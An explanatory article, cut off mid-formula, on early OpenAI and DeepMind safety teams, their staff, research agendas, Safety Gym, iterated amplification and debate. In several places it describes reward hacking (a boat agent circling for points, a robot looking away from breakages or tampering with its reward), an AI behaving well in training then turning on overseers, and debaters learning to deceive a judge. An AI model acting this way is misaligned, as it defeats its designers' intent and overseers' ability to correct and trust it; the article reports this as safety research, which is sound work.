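# Early safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2016 to 2021, and the research agendas behind them

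## The two teams and the people in them, 2016 to 2021

Between 2016 and 2021, two small groups of researchers did most of the industrial research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. One group worked at OpenAI in San Francisco, the other at DeepMind in London. Both companies hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and both hired people to study how such a system could go wrong. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. A few researchers later moved from one company to the other, and in 2020 and 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic, which became a competitor of both.

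### Networks, rewards and alignment

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Instead of writing rules for the task, engineers show the network many examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pushmeet Kohli, who led one of DeepMind's safety teams, told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, that programmers used to specify how a machine should do something and now specify what they want done. Their specification is only partial, because any set of examples leaves most cases open. Someone has to check whether the network learned what the programmers intended or just memorized the examples.

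A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a text. If it has enough weights and is trained on enough text, it can answer questions, summarize and write code by continuing what a person has typed. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are language models.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called the reward after each step. Training changes the agent to increase the expected value of its total reward, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and so on. Researchers often give later rewards less weight. The agent gets no correct answers to copy and no other description of its task, so a mistake in the reward trains it toward the wrong goal.

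OpenAI had a well-known case with a boat-racing game, which Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, retold in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The researchers wanted the boat to finish the course quickly, but the game gave points for running over buoys, and in one small lagoon the buoys kept coming back. The agent learned to circle in the lagoon and never finished. Leike compared this with the 37th move in a game that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. No human would have made that move, and by Leike's account it turned the game. Both systems did something people had not thought of, but AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what everyone wanted, while the boat agent was rewarded for something that usually went along with winning. Training the agents to copy people would have prevented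 both the circling and the 37th move.

Researchers at the two labs defined alignment in slightly different words. Paul Christiano, who had by then left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, told Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on alignment research, that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its users want. By that definition, a system that tries to do what its users want but fails is still aligned. Leike spoke of agents that act in accordance with the user's intentions, which seems to require the right behavior too. Researchers at both labs distinguished alignment from capabilities, meaning what a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. Leike also used the wider term "AI safety", though he told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he thought it was a poor name because it suggests that all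 other AI research is unsafe.

### OpenAI

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training, came to OpenAI from Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had joined around July 2016. OpenAI announced his arrival that August, together with that of Jack Clark, a technology journalist who became Strategy and Communications Director and whose job included policy. Amodei had just been a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents in machine-learning systems. He said OpenAI attracted him because it had talented researchers and because he could think about safety there in the context of ongoing AI research.

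In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 people, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Christiano had just finished a doctorate in learning theory, but he had coauthored "Concrete Problems" and his blog on alignment already had a following.

Even then, Amodei did not work only on safety. He told Wiblin that the team did some strategy work on getting AI developers to cooperate with each other. He had also worked on Universe, a platform that let agents play thousands of browser games. He liked it partly as a test bed for safety, because researchers could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and watch how it misbehaved. A capabilities researcher would have wanted the same platform for other reasons. This overlap existed from the start, so it is hard to tell from job titles which OpenAI work counts as safety work.

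In November 2017, TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* introduced him as "Team Lead for Safety Research at OpenAI". According to his LinkedIn profile, he held that role until 2018, when he became director of research, and he was later vice president of research. Amodei writes on his website that as vice president he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He is often described as the "former head of OpenAI's safety team", which is true of his first two years there but leaves out the larger job he held in the next two.

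Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) gives the fullest account of several of the others. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, so he saw DeepMind's team from the inside but knows OpenAI's early years second-hand. He also argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI, and he says he does not take people's stated motives as authoritative, so his essay is more useful for learning where people worked than why.

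According to Ngo, John Schulman was at OpenAI from the beginning. He was another coauthor of "Concrete Problems", but he worked mainly on reinforcement learning, and by 2021 on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web. Around 2018, Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. He had moved to DeepMind by 2020. In a group called Clarity, Chris Olah led work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behavior by examining its internal parts.

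At the end of 2020, the main alignment group at OpenAI, apart from Olah's, was the seven-member Reflection team, which later became the Alignment team. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee, gives the team's size in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). He also put the company's research staff in August 2022 at roughly 100 people on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Filan says that Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team.

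Readers may reasonably question Hilton's account. OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer reviewed his draft, and in March 2026 he added a warning that the company's leaders have a strong tendency to make misleading statements. But he did not withdraw his headcounts, and the figure of seven is easy to check because the team members are named on a paper they published about training models to summarize text.

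### DeepMind

DeepMind's safety team seems to have started without an announcement. On 25 November 2016 Business Insider reported that the company had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group, and that it was unclear when the group had formed. Ngo credits Shane Legg with founding it as the technical AGI safety team, and remembers it as recently created when he arrived in 2018. Either Ngo counts 2016 or earlier as recent, or the group existed for a while before it took that name. Leike's account suggests that the team took shape in 2016. He told Wiblin and Harris that it was very small and still being built up when he applied, and that all three of DeepMind's founders interviewed him.

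Legg had worried about AGI for longer than most people in the industry, and had given talks on its risks before DeepMind existed. He also set up a second, more secretive group, the AGI team, which trained agents to control bodies in simulated worlds. Some of Ngo's friends at the company called it the "danger team". So at DeepMind too, the same person backed both safety work and work toward AGI.

The three hires of 2016 had little in common. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had cofounded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. In her profile on the institute's site, *Victoria Krakovna*, she says she became convinced of the importance of AI safety in graduate school. Ortega had a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and applied ideas from information theory and statistical physics to decision-making. Leike had written his thesis under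 Marcus Hutter in Canberra on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that cannot be built because it weighs the predictions of every possible computer program. He then spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and there or soon after he stopped thinking that theory was the best use of his time. He told the Future of Life Institute that reinforcement learning with neural networks had begun to work and hardly any of the existing theory applied to it, whereas anyone could take an existing agent and run experiments.

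DeepMind's team grew slowly. In March 2018 Leike said that it still did not have many people and that it lacked candidates who had a machine-learning doctorate and also wanted to work on safety. Ngo remembers that, with few such candidates, the team mostly hired people without a conventional machine-learning background, because it took AGI far more seriously than the rest of DeepMind did.

By December 2019 DeepMind's safety team had three parts, which Leike described to the Future of Life Institute. One modeled what incentives an agent would have in different situations. A second tried to work out how DeepMind's best agents made decisions, by studying their behavior and looking inside their networks. Leike led the third, agent alignment, which worked on learning rewards from human feedback. DeepMind had separate teams for ethics research and policy.

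Kohli's "safe and robust AI" team was also separate. He had come from Microsoft Research in about 2017, and his researchers tested networks for rare failures and looked for mathematical proofs that a network would stay within given bounds. He told Wiblin and Harris that his team and the AGI safety team were sister teams that shared techniques. His team looked at problems happening now, while the AGI safety team looked at very hard ones that he expected within a few years. He thought the underlying problems were much the same, except for the language used to instruct a system. One can say precisely what a system for a single narrow task should do, but it is much less clear how to do that for a system that can take on any problem.

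The two labs were on good terms. In 2017, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI and Leike and Legg at DeepMind, with two colleagues, published a paper on learning a reward from people's choices between video clips. In spring 2018, Leike said he wanted the companies to work together more closely. He moved to OpenAI in early 2021. Filan (2023) says in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he had spent four years at DeepMind.

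### Dates and sizes

| Person | Positions, 2016 to 2021 | What the dates rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI from mid-2016; led the safety team until about 2018; then director and vice president of research until late 2020 | Start: notice by OpenAI. Later roles: profile pages |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI's safety team by July 2017; later ran language-model alignment; left around the start of 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center | Start: Wiblin. Departure: approximate |
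| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI around 2018; DeepMind by 2020 | Recollection of Ngo |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability at OpenAI until the split at the end of 2020 | Hilton, writing in 2022 |
| John Schulman | OpenAI throughout | Recollection of Ngo |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind from 2016; led agent alignment by December 2019; OpenAI from early 2021 | Business Insider; Future of Life Institute; Filan |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind from November 2016 | Business Insider |
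| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind by November 2016 | Business Insider |
| Shane Legg | Cofounder of DeepMind; founded its technical AGI safety team, probably by 2016 | Founding role: recollection of Ngo |

| Group | Leader | Size or structure, with date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original safety team | Amodei | 2 people, a third about to start (July 2017) |
| OpenAI, language-model alignment (Reflection) | Christiano | 7 people (end of 2020, from an account of 2022) |
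| OpenAI, interpretability (Clarity) | Olah | – |
| OpenAI, policy | Clark, from August 2016 | About 15 researchers (August 2022) |
| DeepMind, technical AGI safety | Legg as founder | "Very small" (2016, from recollection); three subteams (December 2019) |
| DeepMind, safe and robust AI | Kohli | – |

Records like these show who worked where, but not much about how valuable the research was. The agendas each team published show how it saw the problem. Support for its ideas has to come from theoretical arguments, controlled experiments, case studies of single networks, and toy environments simple enough to isolate one kind of failure. The evidence about why people left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 is largely testimony, some of it from people with a stake in the answer. Judging whether safety researchers sped up AI development requires estimating what would have happened without them, which no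 experiment can check.

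## How each team's published agenda divided the problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which set out five research problems, was the closest thing OpenAI's safety team had to a founding agenda. Only one of its six authors, John Schulman, was at OpenAI when it was published. Three were at Google Brain, one was at Stanford, and one was at Berkeley. Three of these five later joined OpenAI.

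Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind wrote the company's agenda as the first post on its safety team's new blog in September 2018. Victoria Krakovna, under the username Vika, announced it on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018).

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by cause, while Ortega and Maini sorted the jobs engineers must do to prevent or contain them.

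### Five problems and three sources of accident

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind but the system they built for it did something harmful and unexpected. They left privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy to other researchers. They also excluded superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals, because they thought such scenarios led to imprecise speculation and that ordinary machine learning offered enough to study. *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), Google's announcement of the paper, likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as minor at the time but likely to matter for future systems.

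The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers can go wrong at three points: when they choose its objective, when they check its work against that objective, and when the robot learns.

If the objective is wrong, even a perfect learner with unlimited data will do harm. One such harm is a *negative side effect*. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything else in the building that the robot should leave alone. A general penalty on changing the environment would cover all of it, but someone would first have to define "change".

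The simplest penalty the paper considers is a distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state sᵢ and the starting state s₀. A robot with that penalty would resist all change, including changes made by people in the office. The designers could instead compare the robot's future with one in which it does nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous if the robot is holding up a heavy box. The size of the penalty also depends on how they describe the state, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

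Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's influence, as measured by empowerment, which is roughly how much information the robot's actions can carry into its future state. They found two problems with this approach. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot either presses it or doesn't. Penalizing empowerment could also give the robot a reason to smash the vase now, to remove the option of breaking it later.

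A wrong objective can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that these failures have general causes, so telling designers to be more careful would not be enough. One cause is that a measure that closely tracks success can stop doing so once it is rewarded. An office robot's use of bleach may be a good sign of how much it has cleaned, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Another cause is that a computer or sensor has to calculate the reward, and an agent with enough access could tamper with it. The paper suggested trip wires, which are weaknesses that researchers deliberately plant and monitor, but conceded that a capable agent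 might see through them.

*Scalable oversight* is the problem that arises when designers know what they want but cannot check for it often. They might want the office to be in a state that would please its user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper's main proposal was to let an agent see its reward in only some episodes and judge it on all of them. It suggested first showing the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes on simple control tasks, then trying Atari games, and eventually taking the rewards directly from people. In 2016 the problem was that people had too little time to check. Researchers later used the same term for supervising work that people could not judge unaided even if they had the time.

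The remaining accidents happen when the objective is right but the robot learns from too little data or badly chosen data. *Safe exploration* deals with the danger of trying things out. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Programmers can give a robot helicopter an emergency climb because they know what a helicopter must avoid, but they could not do the same for an agent that runs a power grid. The authors thought this was probably the most studied of the five problems.

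The last problem, *distributional shift*, arises when a system meets situations unlike those it trained on. The robot may use harsh factory chemicals in an office, or wash the office pet with soap. If p₀ is the distribution of situations in training and p* the distribution in use, the goal in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was a model that often does well on p* and can detect when it is doing badly. One standard method assumes that each input x still has the same correct answers y, so that p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). It then weights each training example in proportion to p*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count more. The method breaks down when the two distributions are far apart, because a few examples get enormous weights. The paper's greater concern was that nobody can test the assumption, so the system could fail without warning.

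### Specification, robustness and assurance

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, sorted safety problems into specification and robustness. Ortega, who had coauthored that paper, and Maini added a third category, assurance, in 2018.

*Specification* means making a system's goal match what its designers want. Ortega and Maini distinguished three versions of that goal. The ideal specification is what the designers wish for, whether or not they could write it down. The design specification is what they build in, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the goal an observer would infer from the system's behavior. In the boat race, the ideal was to finish quickly, the design gave points for buoys, and the revealed goal was to circle in the lagoon. A specification problem is a mismatch between the ideal and revealed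 versions. It can arise when designers translate their wishes into a reward, or later, when the trained system behaves as if it had a different goal from the one they wrote.

*Robustness* means keeping a system within safe limits under unfamiliar conditions or hostile inputs. Engineers can try to prevent failures, for example by making the system more cautious when it is uncertain. They can also design it to recover, so that after going wrong it returns to safe behavior or at least fails gently. Ortega and Maini put both safe exploration and distributional shift in this category, and borrowed the example of a robot that washes a pet.

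*Assurance* covers what people do with a system after building it. They monitor it by reading its internal workings or analyzing its behavior, and they enforce limits on it, mainly by being able to interrupt it or switch it off. The organizers of the 2019 *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also applied the term to the time before a system goes into operation.

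These boundaries were new and not very firm. The gridworlds paper classified letting people interrupt an agent safely as a specification problem, but ten months later Ortega and Maini put it under assurance. They wrote that their views would "inevitably evolve", and claimed only that the three areas were a useful way to sort current and future research.

### One broken vase, two diagnoses

Suppose a delivery robot earns points for each parcel it drops off and loses a point for each second it takes. On its way down a hallway, it breaks a vase. The broken vase alone isn't enough to determine what went wrong.

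| What happened | In the 2016 list | In DeepMind's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The reward covered only parcels and time, and cutting the corner saved a second | Negative side effects | Specification: design falls short of ideal |
| The robot lost points for breakages its camera recorded, so it learned to look away | Reward hacking | Specification: design falls short of ideal |
| The owner would have objected, but inspects the hallway once a month | Scalable oversight | Specification: design falls short of ideal |
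| The robot was trying out a new route | Safe exploration | Robustness: prevention |
| In training, every obstacle had been a cardboard box | Distributional shift | Robustness: prevention |
| The robot fell on the vase, got up and hit a second one | No separate entry | Robustness: recovery |
| The reward penalized breakages and the robot knew about vases, but it had learned to care only about speed | No clear entry | Specification: revealed departs from design |
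| A technician saw the planned route and could not tell that it was dangerous | No separate entry | Assurance: monitoring |
| A technician saw the danger and had no way to stop the robot | Mentioned under side effects | Assurance: enforcement |
| Nobody had told the staff to keep the robot's route clear | None | None |

The 2016 list separates three failures that DeepMind's scheme groups together, and they need different remedies. If the designers forgot to penalize a robot for breaking vases, they need a better reward. If the owner is too busy to check the robot's work, a better reward will not help, and the designers need ways to train the robot on the owner's judgment that take less of the owner's time. OpenAI's later work on human feedback started from that difficulty.

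DeepMind's scheme gives more attention to what happens after training. Amodei and colleagues mentioned that people should be able to shut an agent down and called this an interesting problem in its own right, but they discussed it under side effects and gave it no section. DeepMind's scheme also more easily accommodates a system that learns a different goal from the one its reward describes. Amodei and colleagues traced most learning failures in 2016 to poor data or a model that was too simple, which does not quite cover a capable robot with plenty of data and the wrong goal.

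People using DeepMind's scheme have not always agreed on how to classify a broken vase. 80,000 Hours, which published the interviews with Kohli and Leike, treated it as a specification problem, illustrating DeepMind's work on side effects with a vase in the way of a system looking for the quickest path. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates robustness with a robot vacuum that breaks a vase because it has never seen one and does not understand that it is fragile. Both classifications are correct for their examples, but someone who finds a broken vase does not know which cause applies. The cause affects the fix, because a penalty on side effects will not do much for a robot that cannot recognize a fragile object.

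Neither agenda settles whose wishes count. *Social Impact*, a textbook section that reuses the five problems, describes a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though it may be unable to avoid ants outdoors. Somebody had to decide that the robot must avoid cats but not ants. The phrase "ideal specification" names that decision, but the robot's owner, the delivery company and a neighbor with a cat may each have a different ideal.

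Both schemes cover only the technical system, so neither includes the untidy hallway in the last row of the table. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for difficulties that existing frameworks did not address. It interprets the 2016 list as sorting failures by where they occur in technical design. An investigator who follows the list will look at the robot's reward before asking who was in charge of the building. That may be the right order for a machine-learning researcher, but an accident report would need to cover both.

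### What the labs then worked on

OpenAI followed the 2016 list most closely in its work on safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues had asked for a varied set of toy environments in which careless agents get hurt but clever ones can predict the danger. OpenAI released such a set, *Safety Gym*, in 2019, with tools for measuring whether agents respect safety limits while they are still learning. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei noted that most agents were trained in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. They expected more training to move into the real world because some things, such as interactions between people and AI systems, are hard to simulate.

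Packt, a technology publisher, counted 18 environments in the suite. At each step the agent receives a reward for progress on its task and, separately, a cost if it does something unsafe, such as running into clutter. OpenAI recommended constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps the two apart. If π is the agent's way of choosing actions, R(π) its expected total reward and C(π) its expected total cost, then the aim is to

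maximize R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where the designer chooses the limit d. The older habit was to subtract the cost from the reward at some fixed rate λ, and train on R(π) − λC(π). A designer who sets λ too low gets a robot that drives through the clutter, and one who sets it too high may get a robot that hardly moves. So-called Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training: they raise it while the agent is over the limit and lower it when the agent has room to spare. The designer has to say only how much damage is acceptable.

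OpenAI tested two standard algorithms, Lagrangian versions of both, and Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam had helped invent for this purpose. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, existing methods solved the simplest environments easily but could not solve the hardest. Constrained Policy Optimization, though more elaborate than the Lagrangian methods, also stayed within the safety constraints less reliably.

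Safety Gym also has vases, and the agent incurs a cost for touching them, but somebody at OpenAI had to write that cost into the program. The side-effects problem of 2016 arose because designers cannot list everything an agent should avoid disturbing. Safety Gym therefore measures how well an agent can learn under rules that people have already worked out, and is of little use for judging whether those rules are right.

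Across both lists, the two labs' published work up to 2021 was roughly as follows.

| Problem | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Little | A gridworld; penalties for hard-to-reverse changes |
| Reward hacking | The boat-race case | A gridworld; a list of real examples |
| Scalable oversight | Human feedback, amplification, debate | Recursive reward modeling |
| Safe exploration | Safety Gym | A gridworld |
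| Distributional shift | Little under the name of safety | A gridworld |
| Hostile inputs | Occasional papers | A main subject of Kohli's team |
| Interpretability | The Clarity team | Studies of how its best agents made decisions |
| Interruption and shutdown | Little | A gridworld and some theory |

DeepMind covered more of the problems, but a gridworld is a very small environment, and building one for each problem does not amount to a research program on each. Its larger efforts went into learning from human feedback and into Kohli's robustness work. KDnuggets' *DeepMind’s Three Pillars for Building Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2020) lists the main parts of the robustness work as specification testing, robust training and formal verification. In that work, a "specification" is a precise property that engineers can test or prove, which is much narrower than Ortega and Maini's ideal.

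Of the five problems in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", OpenAI put much more work into scalable oversight than into the other four. Its other large safety program, interpretability, was not on the list, although Olah was one of the paper's lead authors. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions language models only in passing, as systems that might confidently produce offensive text. The agenda covered perhaps half of the safety research OpenAI was doing in 2020.

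### Who took up the schemes

DeepMind soon used the new vocabulary in its own research. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published two months after the blog post, makes a central assumption that a system can learn what its users intend. The paper restates this as the assumption that the system can learn to avoid specification problems. On *We want AI to benefit the world*, a general page about its work, DeepMind described all its safety teams as working on specification, robustness and assurance.

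People who had not helped develop the scheme then adopted it. The ICLR workshop used the three words as its subtitle and listed reward hacking and side effects, two of the problems from 2016, under specification. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories to explain AI safety. It considers some other matters worth attention but outside the subject, including how to train operators and how to fit AI systems into existing networks.

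According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues listed four unsolved problems in 2022: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The first three are close to DeepMind's categories, though some of the names differ. The fourth, systemic safety, concerns the wider setting in which people use a system, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

Other researchers included a much wider range of topics from the start. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) covered forecasts of when AGI would arrive, what would happen afterwards and what governments might do about it. Everitt also coauthored the gridworlds paper, so at least one person close to DeepMind's team had a longer list of topics in mind than the one on its blog.

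### What a public agenda leaves out

An agenda is good evidence of how researchers wanted other people to see a problem. It is weaker evidence of what they did, as the absence of interpretability from the 2016 list shows, and weaker still of what worried them most. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Leike gave DeepMind's safety team a talk in 2019 arguing that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks almost nobody else at the company except Legg was sympathetic to this view. Ortega and Maini's scheme gives no dates, so a reader could not tell from it how soon the team expected to need its off-switches.

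DeepMind's safety team may have been under pressure to limit what it said publicly. A former DeepMind communications employee, commenting on Ngo's essay in 2026, recalled that the company discouraged public talk of existential risk. Ortega and Maini's introduction, which the blog post *How DeepMind Plans to Build Safe AI* (2018) reprinted, is consistent with this. It mentions "possible near-term and long-term risks" but does not say what the long-term ones are. Many technical researchers would have written the same thing without pressure, though. Amodei and colleagues had avoided extreme scenarios two years earlier and gave a scientific reason. The former employee's account is also one person's memory from years before, and any such policy had gaps, since Leike discussed his work in 2019 on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which exists largely because of existential risk.

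DeepMind talks differently now. *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) reported that DeepMind researchers had warned in a safety paper of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk."

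## Amplification and debate: the theoretical arguments and their tests

Paul Christiano did much to shape OpenAI's emphasis on scalable oversight. He had been writing about learning from human judgments since 2015, two years before he started full-time at the company. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he listed the premises he had begun with and still held.

He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with help from AI, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take the actions they rated highly. He contrasted this with writing human values down as a formula. He expected simple versions of his approach to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well in training, then turn on its overseers too fast for them to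 react. He did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. Either way, he thought many of the possible fixes would still require learning from expensive human judgments.

Because of that last premise, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came first, and methods for improving the feedback would follow. Geoffrey Irving, who according to Christiano joined OpenAI in mid-2017, had a similar plan, with debate as the second step.

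### When people cannot judge the work

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where the training signal could come from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, but judging whether someone is driving well requires a person. Other tasks, such as designing a city's transit system, are "beyond human scale". People can give an opinion on a design, but it may be a poor one, and if they wait to see how well the system works, each new piece of evidence takes ten years.

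For such a task, engineers tend to pick something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, which can lead to reward hacking. Christiano and his coauthors wanted a training signal that would stay accurate as the work got harder to judge.

### Iterated amplification

Their method starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the person working with several copies of the model as assistants. Training then goes around a loop:

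1. The person takes a question, asks the copies of X some smaller questions that would help, reads their answers, and answers the original question.
2. X learns to predict that final answer directly, without splitting the question up.
3. The person takes new questions, now with copies of the improved X as assistants.

Suppose the question is which of two transit plans is better. The person might ask which one serves riders better, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into what similar projects cost and how each plan differs from them.

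At first X answers at random, but the person can look up what one similar project cost, and X learns to answer questions like that. The person can then estimate construction costs by asking X about several projects and adjusting for the differences. X learns to make that estimate in one step, and the person can use the estimate when working out the total cost. Many rounds later, the person can ask X about cost, service and risk, and only has to weigh the answers. This requires value judgments, such as how much disruption a cheaper system is worth, and X is supposed to learn those too.

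If each question splits into three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the answer at the top depends on 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom, though the person never reads more than three answers at a time. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if all goes well, the trained model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would produce. To save the person's time, they also trained a second model to imitate how the person chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers.

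This assumes that a person with several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, X still has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues noted that human organizations outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies of a model would not have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the difficulty lay in how the parts interact. People can vouch only for what they understand. If thousands of well-meaning assistants each handle a small question and none of them sees the whole plan, they could carry out a plan they would all object to. Yudkowsky asked how workers who each had only one day, enough time to learn algebra, could together invent a technique that depends on calculus, unless they were blindly running a program that none of them understood.

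Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment came from particular pressures in training, and he hoped to start with weak agents free of those pressures and combine them in ways that added ability without adding the pressures back. He agreed that if the aligned parts together carried out a harmful search, the method would have gained nothing. He thought the real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. Richard Ngo, looking back in *What just happened?*, broadly sided with Yudkowsky.

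Christiano also paid people for objections. According to *Prize for probable problems*, he awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai for points about how hard it would be to learn corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces. He awarded another $3,000 to Eric Langlois for arguing that making the combined system more secure against manipulation than its parts would be harder than expected.

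### Five puzzles and no people

Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiment could not settle the argument with Yudkowsky, because no person took part. A short program took the place of H, the human, and the questions came from five puzzles that split cleanly into smaller parts.

In one puzzle the model sees a rule σ for rearranging 64 items and has to say where item x ends up after k applications of the rule. For k = 13, the program uses

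σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))).

It queries X for where x goes after six applications, then for where an item starting there goes after six more, and looks up the last step itself.

| Puzzle | What the model has to find | Calls to the program that splits questions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item goes after up to 63 rearrangements | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one variable in a chain of definitions | 6,000 |
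| Union find | The label on the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification never gave X the correct answers to the hard questions, but X still solved all five puzzles almost as fast, with about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed far fewer calls to the program because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it.

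Errors stayed manageable even though each round learned from the last. In the rearrangement puzzle, accuracy dropped slightly with each extra level, since one answer depended on several others. The training procedure moved on to larger puzzles only when X was predicting at least 85 percent of its targets.

So the loop can be stable without an outside measure of success, which was in doubt in 2018. But Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether people can split up interesting real tasks, the point Yudkowsky doubted.

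### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Their 2018 paper, *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the copy that gave the most true, useful information. After training, users can take the model's answer without holding a debate.

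Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked wrongly if the debate had stopped earlier, but it continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It also follows a single line of argument, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case instead of listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali.

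Debate depends on what Irving and his coauthors called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Training a powerful system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive, and the three authors used almost those words as a heading. They answered that ordinary reinforcement learning can already produce agents that fool whoever rewards them, and that in debate the opponent has a reason to expose the deception. Debate also doesn't require anyone to lie, since both debaters may give the same answer. The authors considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but the judge has no independent test of honesty, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

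### What the complexity result says

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the question. "Polynomial" time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, which is a rough definition of "feasible". The class P contains the problems a polynomial-time judge can solve alone. NP contains those for which such a judge can check a solution someone else has found, as with a Sudoku.

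Debate allows more. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y. Alice can win a two-statement debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

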